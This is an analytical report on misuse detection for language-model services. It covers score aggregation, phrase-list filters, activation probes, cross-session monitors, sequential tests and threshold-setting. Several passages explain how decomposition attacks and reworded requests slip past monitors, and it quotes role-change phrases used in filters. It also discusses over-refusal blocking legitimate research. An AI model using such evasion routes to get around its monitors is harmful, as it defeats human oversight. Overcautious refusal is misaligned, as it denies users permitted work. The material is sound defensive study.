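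Clio is better at finding kinds of false positives than at measuring how common they are. Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it could also hide a service's only toxicologist, whose work keeps triggering flags. Claude's summaries could repeat a classifier's mistake, for instance by describing a penetration test as an attempted break-in. A group's description also can't show what each person intended, so if a thief and a student of payment fraud ask the same questions, Clio will probably group them together.

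## Scoring risk across turns and sessions

Many detectors score each message and then combine the scores into one number for the conversation. This number changes as the conversation grows, and the rule for combining scores affects which benign users score above the threshold.

### Four ways to combine message scores

Suppose a detector gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The table applies four rules to invented scores for one attacker and three benign users. The sum with decay multiplies the old total by 0.8 before adding each new score, and the table gives the highest total reached.

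| | Highest message | Average | Running sum | Sum with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief: ten messages at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Novelist: fifth message at 0.8, nine others at 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Toxicologist: ten messages at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Home renovator: 100 messages at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

Using the highest message score harms people who ask one blunt question, such as the novelist. It also harms people who have long conversations, because more messages give the detector more chances to err.

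The average protects the novelist here only because of the nine ordinary messages. If the novelist opened a new chat and asked only the alarming question, the average would be 0.8. Averages also ignore persistence. *Peak + Accumulation* proves that if every message scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5, whether there is one message or twenty.

A running sum increases with persistence, but it gives the highest score to the renovator, who has only sent a lot of messages. With decay, old messages gradually stop counting, so the renovator's total never exceeds 0.5. Decay mainly harms people who do concentrated work, such as a student who asks a whole term's questions the night before an exam.

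None of the four rules ranks the thief first. The toxicologist scores higher than the thief on every message, so no rule that rewards higher scores could rank the thief above the toxicologist. To tell them apart, a provider needs better message scores or other evidence.

A running sum can also correct for length by subtracting what an ordinary message would score. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks early, converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds the difference to a total that can never fall below zero. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, for cumulative sum. The total stays near zero in an ordinary conversation but should climb to the alarm threshold in an attack. If the total is in a range just below the threshold, the system runs a further check.

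This correction is fair to the renovator but not to the toxicologist, whose ordinary messages are riskier than average. If a typical benign message has a risk score of 5% and each of the toxicologist's has 12%, the total rises by about 0.95 per message. The total would pass an alarm threshold of 10 at the eleventh message, even though the detector rated each message only 12% likely to be harmful.

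### The Peak + Accumulation formula

*Peak + Accumulation* combines several of these ideas in a formula for filters that sit between an application and a language model. These filters must work quickly and without calling a language model, so they look for listed phrases. The phrases fall into weighted categories. Telling the model to change its role or mode counts 0.5, planting an instruction for later counts 0.4, and claiming an authority's approval and probing for a way around the rules each count 0.3. A message's score is the sum of the weights it matches, up to 1.

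The formula then adds five terms, caps the total at 1 and flags the conversation at 0.7 or above.

| Term | Amount added | A benign user it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | The highest message score | Someone who uses one listed phrase |
| Persistence | 0.45 × the share of messages with a match | A novelist who starts every scene by assigning a role |
| Diversity | 0.15 for each category after the first | A novelist whose characters also include a commanding officer |
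| Escalation | 0.2 if scores rise at every step over at least the last three turns | A student whose questions become bolder |
| Repetition | 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of messages are nearly the same | A writer who pastes in four drafts of one paragraph |

Suppose the novelist tells the model to take on a role in two messages out of ten. The peak is 0.5 and persistence adds 0.09, for a total of 0.59, so the filter doesn't flag the conversation. If the novelist does this in five messages out of ten, persistence adds 0.225, and the filter flags the conversation at a total of 0.725. The repetition bonus equals the threshold, so the writer with four long, similar drafts would be flagged without using any listed phrases.

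In the paper's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.20%). Its precision was 81.5% (534 of 655 flags), but attacks made up 5.5% of the test set. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 attacks. The formula would catch about 91 of them and flag about 12,000 benign conversations, so its precision would be about 0.75%, or one correct flag in 133.

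The false flags on role-play, fiction and discussions of AI came from phrases such as "you are now in character as" and "switch to a different mode". The paper attributes them to imprecise phrase lists and not to the scoring, but the scoring also contributes, because the persistence term raises the score of anyone who keeps using such a phrase, as novelists do throughout a book. The formula flagged none of the 60 benign test conversations that contained only one suspicious sentence each.

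The real false-positive rate could be higher than 1.20%. Nearly all the benign conversations came from WildChat, and the paper kept only those in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which probably excluded some violent fiction. The paper reports tuning the formula on separate conversations, but its chart of the tuning runs shows the same counts (588 and 10,066) and the same error rates as the final test. If these were the same conversations, the results are optimistic.

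The detection rate is weak evidence of how well the formula catches decomposition attacks. The paper assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from sentences it had already sorted into the formula's own categories. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. The paper calls these attacks out of scope because they use innocent language, which phrase lists can't detect. A provider using the formula to find harmful projects split into harmless questions would therefore get false flags but few, if any, true ones.

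### A language model that rereads the conversation

A language model can use context that a sum of message scores leaves out, such as the novelist's explanation of the plot in the first message or how four questions about invoices fit together. Pramod and colleagues tested whole-conversation monitors that reread the history as the conversation grows and give a new rating each time.

A single rating at or above the threshold flags the conversation, which has the same effect as the highest-score rule. If a monitor rates a benign conversation after each of its 28 messages, whether it is flagged depends on the most suspicious of the 28 ratings.

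These monitors may also harm people whom the model has wrongly refused. In the copies of attacks that ended with a refusal, the monitor of overall intent scored the refusal message between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with every model but the smallest. If a monitor scores mistaken refusals similarly, a biologist who asks for help with a harmless protein could be refused and then flagged because of the refusal.

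### Probes, dangerous topics and harmful purposes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra compute. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for one model that has 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million added parameters for a fine-tuned classifier.

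Probes score every token (a word or part of a word), so they also need a rule for combining scores. A study by He and colleagues found that earlier probes gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few technical terms could set off a false alarm in a harmless conversation about biology. Their own probe averages scores over 16 tokens at a time and learns from the eight highest averages together. In training, it is also penalized for uneven scores within a benign conversation. In use, it smooths the scores with a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 10%, so the influence of older scores decays gradually.

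At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new method raised the detection rate by about 36% relative to earlier probes of this kind. Biologists still fared much worse than other users. He and colleagues report a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. With Llama 3.1 8B, their probe scored 96.0% when the benign conversations were general chat, but 68.3% when every conversation was about biology. An earlier probe fell from 93.4% to 19.6%. The harmful conversations in the two sets also differed, so the topic may not explain the whole drop. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can still mistake long expert discussions full of technical terms for malicious planning.

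A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to recognize dangerous topics instead of harmful purposes. If all the harmful examples are about weapons and malware and the harmless ones are about recipes and travel, recognizing either one works equally well in training. To check which one a probe has learned, a developer can write pairs of similarly worded requests on the same topic, one seeking help with harm and the other with legitimate work. A probe that has learned topics will flag both requests instead of only the harmful one.

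In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) ran this test with probes on five models. Schwarz trained each probe on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests and set its threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The main test used 70 matched pairs, written by language models and reviewed by hand. A second test used XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous.

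| Model | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Matched harmless requests flagged (of 70) | Pairs with the harmful request scored higher | XSTest prompts flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 58 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 62 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 65 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 65 | 0 |

The same probes, at the same thresholds, flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, so a developer who had tested them only on XSTest would have wrongly concluded that they produced almost no false positives. The probes' scores partly reflected purpose, since the harmful request usually scored higher than its harmless partner, but nearly all the scores on these topics were above the threshold. Schwarz then set a new threshold for each probe using other matched pairs, and the average of each probe's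 miss rate and false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%.

Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data flagged at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs themselves reduced the average of the two error rates to between 4% and 11% for the three models that Schwarz tested this way.

A classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the requests did nearly as well after the same training, with an average error of 12%. Most of the difference between the paired requests was therefore visible in their wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also found that probes depend on surface features such as trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. A probe on a small Gemma model was about 99% accurate on four sets of malicious prompts, but only 8% to 25% accurate on versions that controlled for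 these features.

Matched pairs test whether a probe can detect a purpose expressed in the text. They can't show that it can detect a purpose the user has left out, because if the student and the thief have identical conversations, the activations are identical and each probe gives both the same score.

### Two hundred conversations by one user

A regular user may have hundreds of conversations a year, and a detector can wrongly flag any of them. If the false-positive rate per conversation is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

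| False-positive rate per conversation | 10 conversations | 50 conversations | 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

A false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation gives a benign user an 18% chance of at least one flag over 200 conversations. At 2%, the chance is 98%, and at the 1.20% rate of Peak + Accumulation, it would be 91%. A detector could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 20,000 to keep the chance at 1%.

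A specialist's flags are not independent, because the cause of the first one usually persists. A toxicologist uses the same technical terms in every conversation, and a penetration tester has the same client for weeks. Suppose that 1 user in 200 is a specialist whom the detector flags in 20% of conversations, and that no one else is ever flagged. If everyone has equally many conversations, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. If flags occurred at random at that rate, 18% of users would have at least one after 200 conversations. In this example only 0.5% do, and each of them has about 40.

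This matters for any rule that waits for several flags. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, only about 1 benign user in 900 would get three flags in 200 conversations, so three flags would look like strong evidence. In the specialist example, practically everyone would get three, usually within the first 20 or so conversations. The second and third flags would add almost no evidence, because the detector would be repeating the same mistake.

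### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for evidence that arrives one piece at a time. Applied to a conversation, it starts with two error rates that the provider is willing to accept: a false-positive rate *f* and a miss rate *m*. After each message, the test updates the likelihood ratio of misuse to benign use for the messages so far. It stops at one of two boundaries:

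flag the user if the ratio reaches (1 − *m*) / *f*

clear the user if the ratio falls to *m* / (1 − *f*)

The detector waits for another message while the score is between the two boundaries. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the boundaries are 900 and about 0.1.

Suppose 60% of messages look suspicious in misuse conversations and 20% do in benign ones. A suspicious message then multiplies the ratio by 3 (60 divided by 20), and an ordinary one halves it (40 divided by 80). The table shows the ratios for two users, both starting at 1.

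| Message | First user | Ratio | Second user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspicious | 3 | Ordinary | 0.5 |
| 2 | Suspicious | 9 | Suspicious | 1.5 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 4.5 | Ordinary | 0.75 |
| 4 | Suspicious | 13.5 | Ordinary | 0.38 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 40.5 | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| 6 | Suspicious | 121.5 | Ordinary | 0.09: clear |
| 7 | Ordinary | 60.8 | | |
| 8 | Suspicious | 182 | | |
| 9 | Suspicious | 547 | | |
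| 10 | Suspicious | 1,640: flag | | |

If its assumptions hold, the test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates. But it does not take the base rate into account. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a ratio of 900 gives odds of 900 to 100,000, so a flag at the boundary has less than a 1% chance of being right. Raising the upper boundary to 100,000 would increase that chance to 50%, and the first user would reach that boundary with only four more suspicious messages in a row.

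Most of the hundredfold gain in certainty from four messages would disappear in a real conversation. The test assumes that, once we know whether a conversation is misuse, each message is independent of the others. In practice, one question leads to the next. A toxicologist who asks about one dose will probably ask about several more, so ten suspicious messages may be little better evidence than the first alone.

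The test also assumes that all benign conversations follow one known pattern. Suppose 60% of the toxicologist's messages look suspicious, the same share as an attacker's. Each suspicious message should then leave the ratio unchanged, but the test multiplies it by 3. The test would therefore flag the toxicologist about 90% of the time, as often as it flags attackers. The stated false-positive rate of 0.1% applies only to users who behave like the average benign user.

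Many conversations also end before the ratio reaches either boundary. Others continue after the test has cleared the user, and an attack may begin later. CUSUM handles late attacks by never letting the total fall below zero, which amounts to restarting the test whenever the evidence points towards innocence. But each restart is another chance for a false flag, and a benign user who chats for long enough will eventually be flagged.

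The proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes that the evidence points towards innocence on average in benign conversations and towards misuse once an attack begins. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations in which attackers had split up their requests. It flagged only 12.1% of the attacks that succeeded. Pratap and colleagues explain that splitting a task into harmless-looking turns removes the upward trend that the method relies on. Honest conversations can show that trend and risk being flagged, as with the toxicologist in the *SafeDream* example.

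### Following a user from one session to the next

A stateful monitor remembers earlier turns or sessions and judges them together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test for monitors that follow a user across sessions. Its harmful users ask parts of biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse to answer. Its benign users ask parts of questions that the models do answer, taken from a public test of hazardous knowledge. Because the benign users also ask about sensitive subjects, the test is harder than one in which they ask about recipes and travel plans. But the researchers drew each user's prompts at random, so no simulated user has a long project, as a toxicologist would.

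One study compared two ways of keeping a user's earlier prompts. A rolling window keeps the latest prompts, so it loses older evidence when the user sends many unrelated ones. A buffer keeps the 30 prompts that a detector scored as most suspicious, however old they are, and a language model reads them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the buffer raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

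At a detection rate of 90%, precision was low for both approaches.

| Harmful share of prompts | Precision, judging single prompts | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer helps most when harmful prompts are rare, but 81% to 87% of its flags were still wrong. Although Brown and colleagues call these percentages false-positive rates, each equals one minus the precision, which is the share of flags that were false. Calculating the share of benign users who were flagged would require the proportion of harmful users in the test, which the results table doesn't give.

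A buffer makes benign users look more suspicious the more they use a service. Suppose that 1 in 200 of a benign user's prompts looks alarming out of context. Someone with 400 prompts would have two alarming prompts in the buffer, along with 28 milder ones. Someone with 6,000 prompts would have 30, enough to fill it. The model that reads the buffer would then receive 30 alarming prompts and none of the 5,970 ordinary ones.

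*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained and ignores what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and identifies the components they contain. Magnet adds these to a single inventory for that user, and flags the user once it contains a set fraction of the components for any attack.

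Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and another that keeps the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions. They tested all three on 336 scenarios.

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Top 20 messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

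Magnet's precision in the table follows from its F1 and detection rate. Isak and Dressman give no false-positive rate. If half of the scenarios were benign, as their description of a balanced set suggests, Magnet flagged about 6 of 168 benign scenarios, or 3.6%. With so few false flags, the true rate could easily be half or twice that. At a false-positive rate of 3.6% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one flag in 480 would be correct. The benign scenarios were ordinary chats and failed attack attempts, so the test doesn't show how often Magnet would flag security professionals.

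Isak and Dressman focus on capability because a user can easily reword a request to sound innocent, whereas the answers show what the user received. This approach should avoid flagging many students and novelists, but it works less well for people who build things. Over a year, a web developer might ask for a login form, an automated email and help with hosting, and so collect every component of the phishing example.

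The inventory also never shrinks. If each session of ordinary work has a 1% chance of adding a given component, the chance that the inventory contains it after 200 sessions is 87%. For an attack with three components, the chance of having all three is about 65% if they are independent. Several people sharing one account would fill its inventory faster, and Magnet could flag them for a combination that none of them had put together.

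## Setting the threshold

The provider has to choose the detector score at which to act. A lower threshold catches more misuse and flags more innocent people. The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, and on how rare misuse is.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is misuse, given everything the detector has read. Write C_FP for the cost of flagging a benign conversation and C_FN for the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the user is innocent with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

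p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for flagging a user is a 50% probability of misuse if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule from a table of costs for the four outcomes, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to computer-security alerts. In Pauker and Kassirer's medical version, which *The threshold model revisited* summarizes, a physician treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating are equally good.

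A threshold also implies how much worse a miss is than a false positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Likewise, a provider that blocks requests with at least a 1% chance of being harmful implicitly treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless block.

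Since *p* depends on the base rate as well as on the conversation, it helps to separate the two. With base rate π, the evidence in the conversation must have a likelihood ratio above

(1 − π) / π × C_FP / C_FN

The table applies this to a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 |
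| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Developers who choose a threshold for its accuracy are using the first row, because accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. In the last row, the provider flags every conversation unless the evidence favours innocence by more than ten to one.

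When a student and a thief ask identical questions about payment fraud, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the provider must flag both or neither. If there are 10,000 such students for each thief, the provider should flag both only if missing a thief is more than 10,000 times as bad as flagging a student.

### Applying the rule to a detector's scores

Suppose that a detector rates the ten million daily conversations from 1 to 10, with the following invented results.

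| Score | Harmful | Benign | Benign for each harmful one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | 4,000 |
| 7–8 | 30 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4–6 | 20 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 1–3 | 10 | 9,568,900 | about 957,000 | just over 0.1 |

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the provider should set the threshold at 7. The detector then catches 70 harmful conversations and flags 31,000 benign ones.

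A provider should judge a threshold by the conversations that score just above it. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 adds 20 catches and 400,000 false flags, or 20,000 false flags per added catch, which is twice the acceptable limit of 10,000. The average at a threshold of 4 is still well under that limit, at about 4,800 false flags per catch (431,000 false flags and 90 catches), because it includes the conversations scoring 7 or higher, which have far fewer false flags per catch.

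If a miss is a million times as costly, even the lowest scores qualify, and the provider should flag all ten million conversations.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

This last result seems to support very broad blocking. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, while a false flag usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time and causes some irritation. On those figures, a miss is far more than a million times as bad as a false flag. By this reasoning, a provider should refuse any request about dangerous biology that is not plainly innocent.

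The arithmetic is correct, but people who make this argument often define the two costs carelessly. In Elkan's full version, each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_FN is the harm that follows if the provider answers a malicious user, minus the harm that follows if it blocks them. C_FP is the benefit of answering an honest user, minus any benefit that remains after a block. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision, because people easily miscount missed opportunities.

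A missed attack should count only for the damage that a block would have prevented, which can be far less than the damage the attack does. Many attackers would fail even with the model's help, and others could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an attack would do a million units of damage, but a block would lower its chance of success by only one percentage point. The block then prevents 10,000 units on average. If a false flag does one unit of harm, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a block rises from 0.1 to 10.

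Anthropic reasons this way in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, where a technique scores zero if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. For example, a jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, before any other tool could would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. But if each provider discounts the harm because its competitors would help the attacker anyway, none of them will block the request.

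False positives do more harm than they appear to if they block valuable work. Fortune (2026) quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, mocking the limits on Claude Fable 5: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Neyshabur thinks that concentrating such capabilities slows science and is a net loss for humanity. This is his opinion, and nobody knows what the blocked researchers would have achieved. The harm is easier to see in security, where a defender who is wrongly blocked from finding a vulnerability can't repair it, which may lead to the kind of break-in the detector was meant to prevent.

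In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment, and both its possible loss and its possible profit grow with the size of the payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Under the cost rule, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2.1%. But the threshold never falls below 1.96%, however large the payment, because the profit on honest payments grows along with the possible loss. Dual-use biology may be similar, since a more detailed answer about a virus is more useful to both vaccine developers and weapon-makers. But it is much less clear whether the benefits grow as fast as the harm of a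 pandemic.

Uncertainty about the harm from errors can justify either broader or narrower blocking. Suppose that a miss probably does 1,000 times as much harm as a false flag, but has a 10% chance of doing a million times as much. The average is about 100,000 times as much, and the likelihood ratio needed to block is about 1. Using the likelier figure alone would give 100. A small chance of catastrophe therefore justifies much broader blocking. But a false flag also has a small chance of doing great harm. If one false flag in 100,000 delayed important work and so did a million times the usual harm, the average harm of a false flag would be eleven times as large, and the evidence needed to block would have to be eleven times as strong.

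A provider doesn't always need an exact cost ratio. In the table of scores, any ratio between 1,000 and 20,000 gives the same threshold of 7. Flores and colleagues suggest comparing detectors in a similar way, by averaging each one's excess cost over only the plausible cost ratios.

The case for broad blocking is strongest in a narrow field where misuse is relatively common. In the earlier example, 1 in 2,500 biology conversations involved misuse. If a miss there does 10,000 times as much harm as a false flag, the likelihood ratio needed is only 0.25, and the provider should block most of the field. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, because the honest users are scientists with much to lose, the ratio needed is 25. So catastrophic risks can justify very broad blocking, but only where the block prevents the catastrophe and does little harm to honest users.

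### Ceilings and review capacity

Because people disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, many developers instead set a ceiling on false positives. They choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a set share of benign conversations. As Pramod and colleagues point out, this requires only the scores of benign conversations, so the developer doesn't need to know how common misuse is. The scores must be fine-grained enough for some threshold to meet the ceiling, and the monitors with no usable threshold at a 2% ceiling had scores that were too coarse.

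Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a statistical guarantee to such a ceiling. If a threshold flags a share *r* of *n* harmless calibration conversations, the simpler of their two methods accepts it only when

(n × r + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ceiling

The false-positive rate then stays within the ceiling on average if later conversations resemble the calibration set. Even with no false flags, *n* conversations can't support a ceiling below 1/(n + 1), so a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 requires about 100,000 conversations. A stricter method keeps the rate within the ceiling at a chosen confidence level, but typically needs more data.

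A detector can keep false flags within a guaranteed limit and still miss a lot of misuse. Schirmer and colleagues tested their methods on conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, with scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. False flags stayed within the limit, but the detection rate never reached 80%. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, the detection rate was close to 100%. The conversations that counted as safe in the first test were failed attacks, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would be falsely flagged.

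Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, do the reverse. They cap the share of attacks missed, then let through as much benign material as possible. Their detectors are language models that answer only "block" or "allow", so the researchers search for suitable instructions instead of setting a threshold on a score. In one test on documents with malicious instructions hidden inside, raising the permitted miss rate from 10% to 30% raised the share of benign documents that passed from 58% to 86%. Even then, the 14% blocked would mean 1.4 million false flags a day on ten million conversations. A cap on misses does not limit false flags, and Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate the guarantee.

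A third rule sets the threshold by how many cases reviewers can handle. Each day, the provider sends them the highest-scoring conversations until their time runs out. Flores and colleagues distinguish this rule from the others because its decisions about different conversations are not independent. Whether a novelist's conversation reaches a reviewer also depends on how other users' conversations scored that day.

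The next table applies the three rules to the invented scores. The cost rule assumes that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, and the ceiling rule allows at most 0.5% of benign conversations to be flagged. The 23 reviewers can read 1,104 conversations a day at ten minutes each, which covers every conversation that scores 9 or 10.

| | Cost rule | Ceiling | 23 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
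| At the start | Threshold 7, catches 70% | Threshold 7, catches 70% | Threshold 9, catches 40% |
| Traffic doubles with the same mix | Same threshold, twice the flags | Same threshold, twice the flags | Read about half of the 9s and 10s, catch 21% |
| Misuse becomes ten times as common | Threshold falls to 4, catches 90% | No change in threshold, catches 70% | Too many 9s and 10s to read, catch 32% |
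| Twice as many benign conversations score 7–8 | No change in threshold, 61,000 false flags | Threshold rises to 9, catches 40% | No change |

When attacks surge, the review rule catches a smaller share of them, even though the cost rule would have the provider flag more. Attackers could make this worse by filling the queue with alarming but harmless conversations. Under the ceiling, if a security firm's employees join the service and push up benign scores, the provider must either let the false-positive rate exceed the ceiling or catch fewer attackers everywhere. The cost rule gives the best response in each row, but only if the provider notices that the base rate has changed. Review capacity is also partly a choice, since a provider can hire more reviewers when the next band of scores is worth reading.

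### Recalibrating for a new base rate

The cost rule needs a true probability, and many detectors produce numbers that only look like one. A detector trained on a collection that is half misuse gives probabilities suited to that collection. Elkan proved a formula for correcting them when only the base rate changes. In terms of odds it is

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of misuse in use / odds of misuse in training)

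If half of the training set is misuse, the training odds of misuse are 1 to 1. Suppose the detector gives a conversation a 99.9% probability of misuse, or odds of 999 to 1. If only 1 in 100,000 conversations in actual use is misuse, the corrected odds are about 1 to 100, so the probability is about 1%.

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 0.01% on the corrected scale and 91% on the uncorrected one. A provider that mixed up the scales and applied the 0.01% threshold to uncorrected scores would flag every conversation except those where the evidence favoured innocence by more than 10,000 to 1.

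Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, developed classifiers on balanced data for 30 medical imaging tasks and then changed how common each condition was. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new prevalence. Recalibrating the scores with an estimate of that prevalence reduced the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average. Of 53 published studies that had used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. Godau and colleagues tested imbalances of at most ten to one, so their experiment provides little evidence about how well recalibration works when misuse is one case in 100,000.

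The correction also requires the original base rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates an implicit base rate from a model's own probabilities. This is harder for a language model told to rate suspicion from 1 to 10, because its ratings aren't probabilities. The provider can still run the model on known harmful and benign conversations and measure the likelihood ratio of each rating, as in the table of scores. This assumes that harmful and benign conversations each look the same in the test as in use. Sheta and colleagues' threshold failed because real chats differ from synthetic ones about cooking and travel, and no formula could have corrected for that.

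A ceiling on the false positive rate doesn't have to be corrected for the base rate of misuse, because it doesn't depend on it. Whenever the users change, though, developers need a fresh sample of benign traffic.

### One score, several thresholds

A provider can respond to a flag by asking a clarifying question, falling back to a less capable model, suspending the account or reporting the user to the police. These responses harm innocent users to very different degrees, so each needs its own threshold. In the next table, one unit is the harm of a needless clarifying question, and each response is assumed to prevent a million units of harm when the user is an attacker. The last column uses the invented scores.

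| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Innocent conversations affected a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 9,999,900 |
| Fallback | 10 | 0.001% | 1 | 431,000 |
| Suspension | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Police report | 1,000,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 0 |

Two of these results look wrong because of the assumption about prevented harm. Asking everyone a clarifying question would make no sense, because most attackers would lie. If the question stopped only one attacker in a hundred, the required likelihood ratio would be 10, and the provider would question about 31,000 innocent users a day.

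Suspending people in 1,000 innocent conversations a day is harder to dismiss, because it would also stop 40 attackers. But if the fallback has already withheld the dangerous answer, the benefit of a suspension is only the later attempts it prevents. If those account for a tenth of the harm, the probability of misuse needed to justify a suspension rises to about 9%. Conversations that score 9 or 10 have only a 3.8% chance of being misuse, so the provider should not suspend anyone without more evidence, such as a second check of the flag.

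*ScopeJudge* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that run security tests. Its monitor checks an agent's actions before they happen, to stop any outside the agreed scope of the test. A miss lets a violation go ahead, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human, who may grow tired of approving such actions. The paper therefore recommends two settings instead of the one with the best F1. One keeps the detection rate high at low cost, and the other raises it as far as possible before precision drops sharply.

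Anthropic says its next-most-capable model may answer most queries that the safeguards block on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An honest user who is flagged then loses only the difference between the two models, so this fallback justifies a lower threshold than a refusal would. But an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer, so the fallback prevents less harm than a refusal.

### Anthropic's safety margin

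The safety margin described earlier is a deliberately low threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company expected Fable 5's wider margin to frustrate users, but accepted the extra false positives so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin also limits what jailbreaks can achieve. Many of them get only slightly past a classifier, and with a wide margin the attacker only gets an answer to a request that was probably harmless anyway. Attackers try repeatedly and look for weak spots, so this is a good reason to set the threshold lower than the harm from a single miss would suggest. Anthropic doesn't publish the probability at which it blocks a request, so outsiders can't work out how much worse it considers a miss than a false positive.

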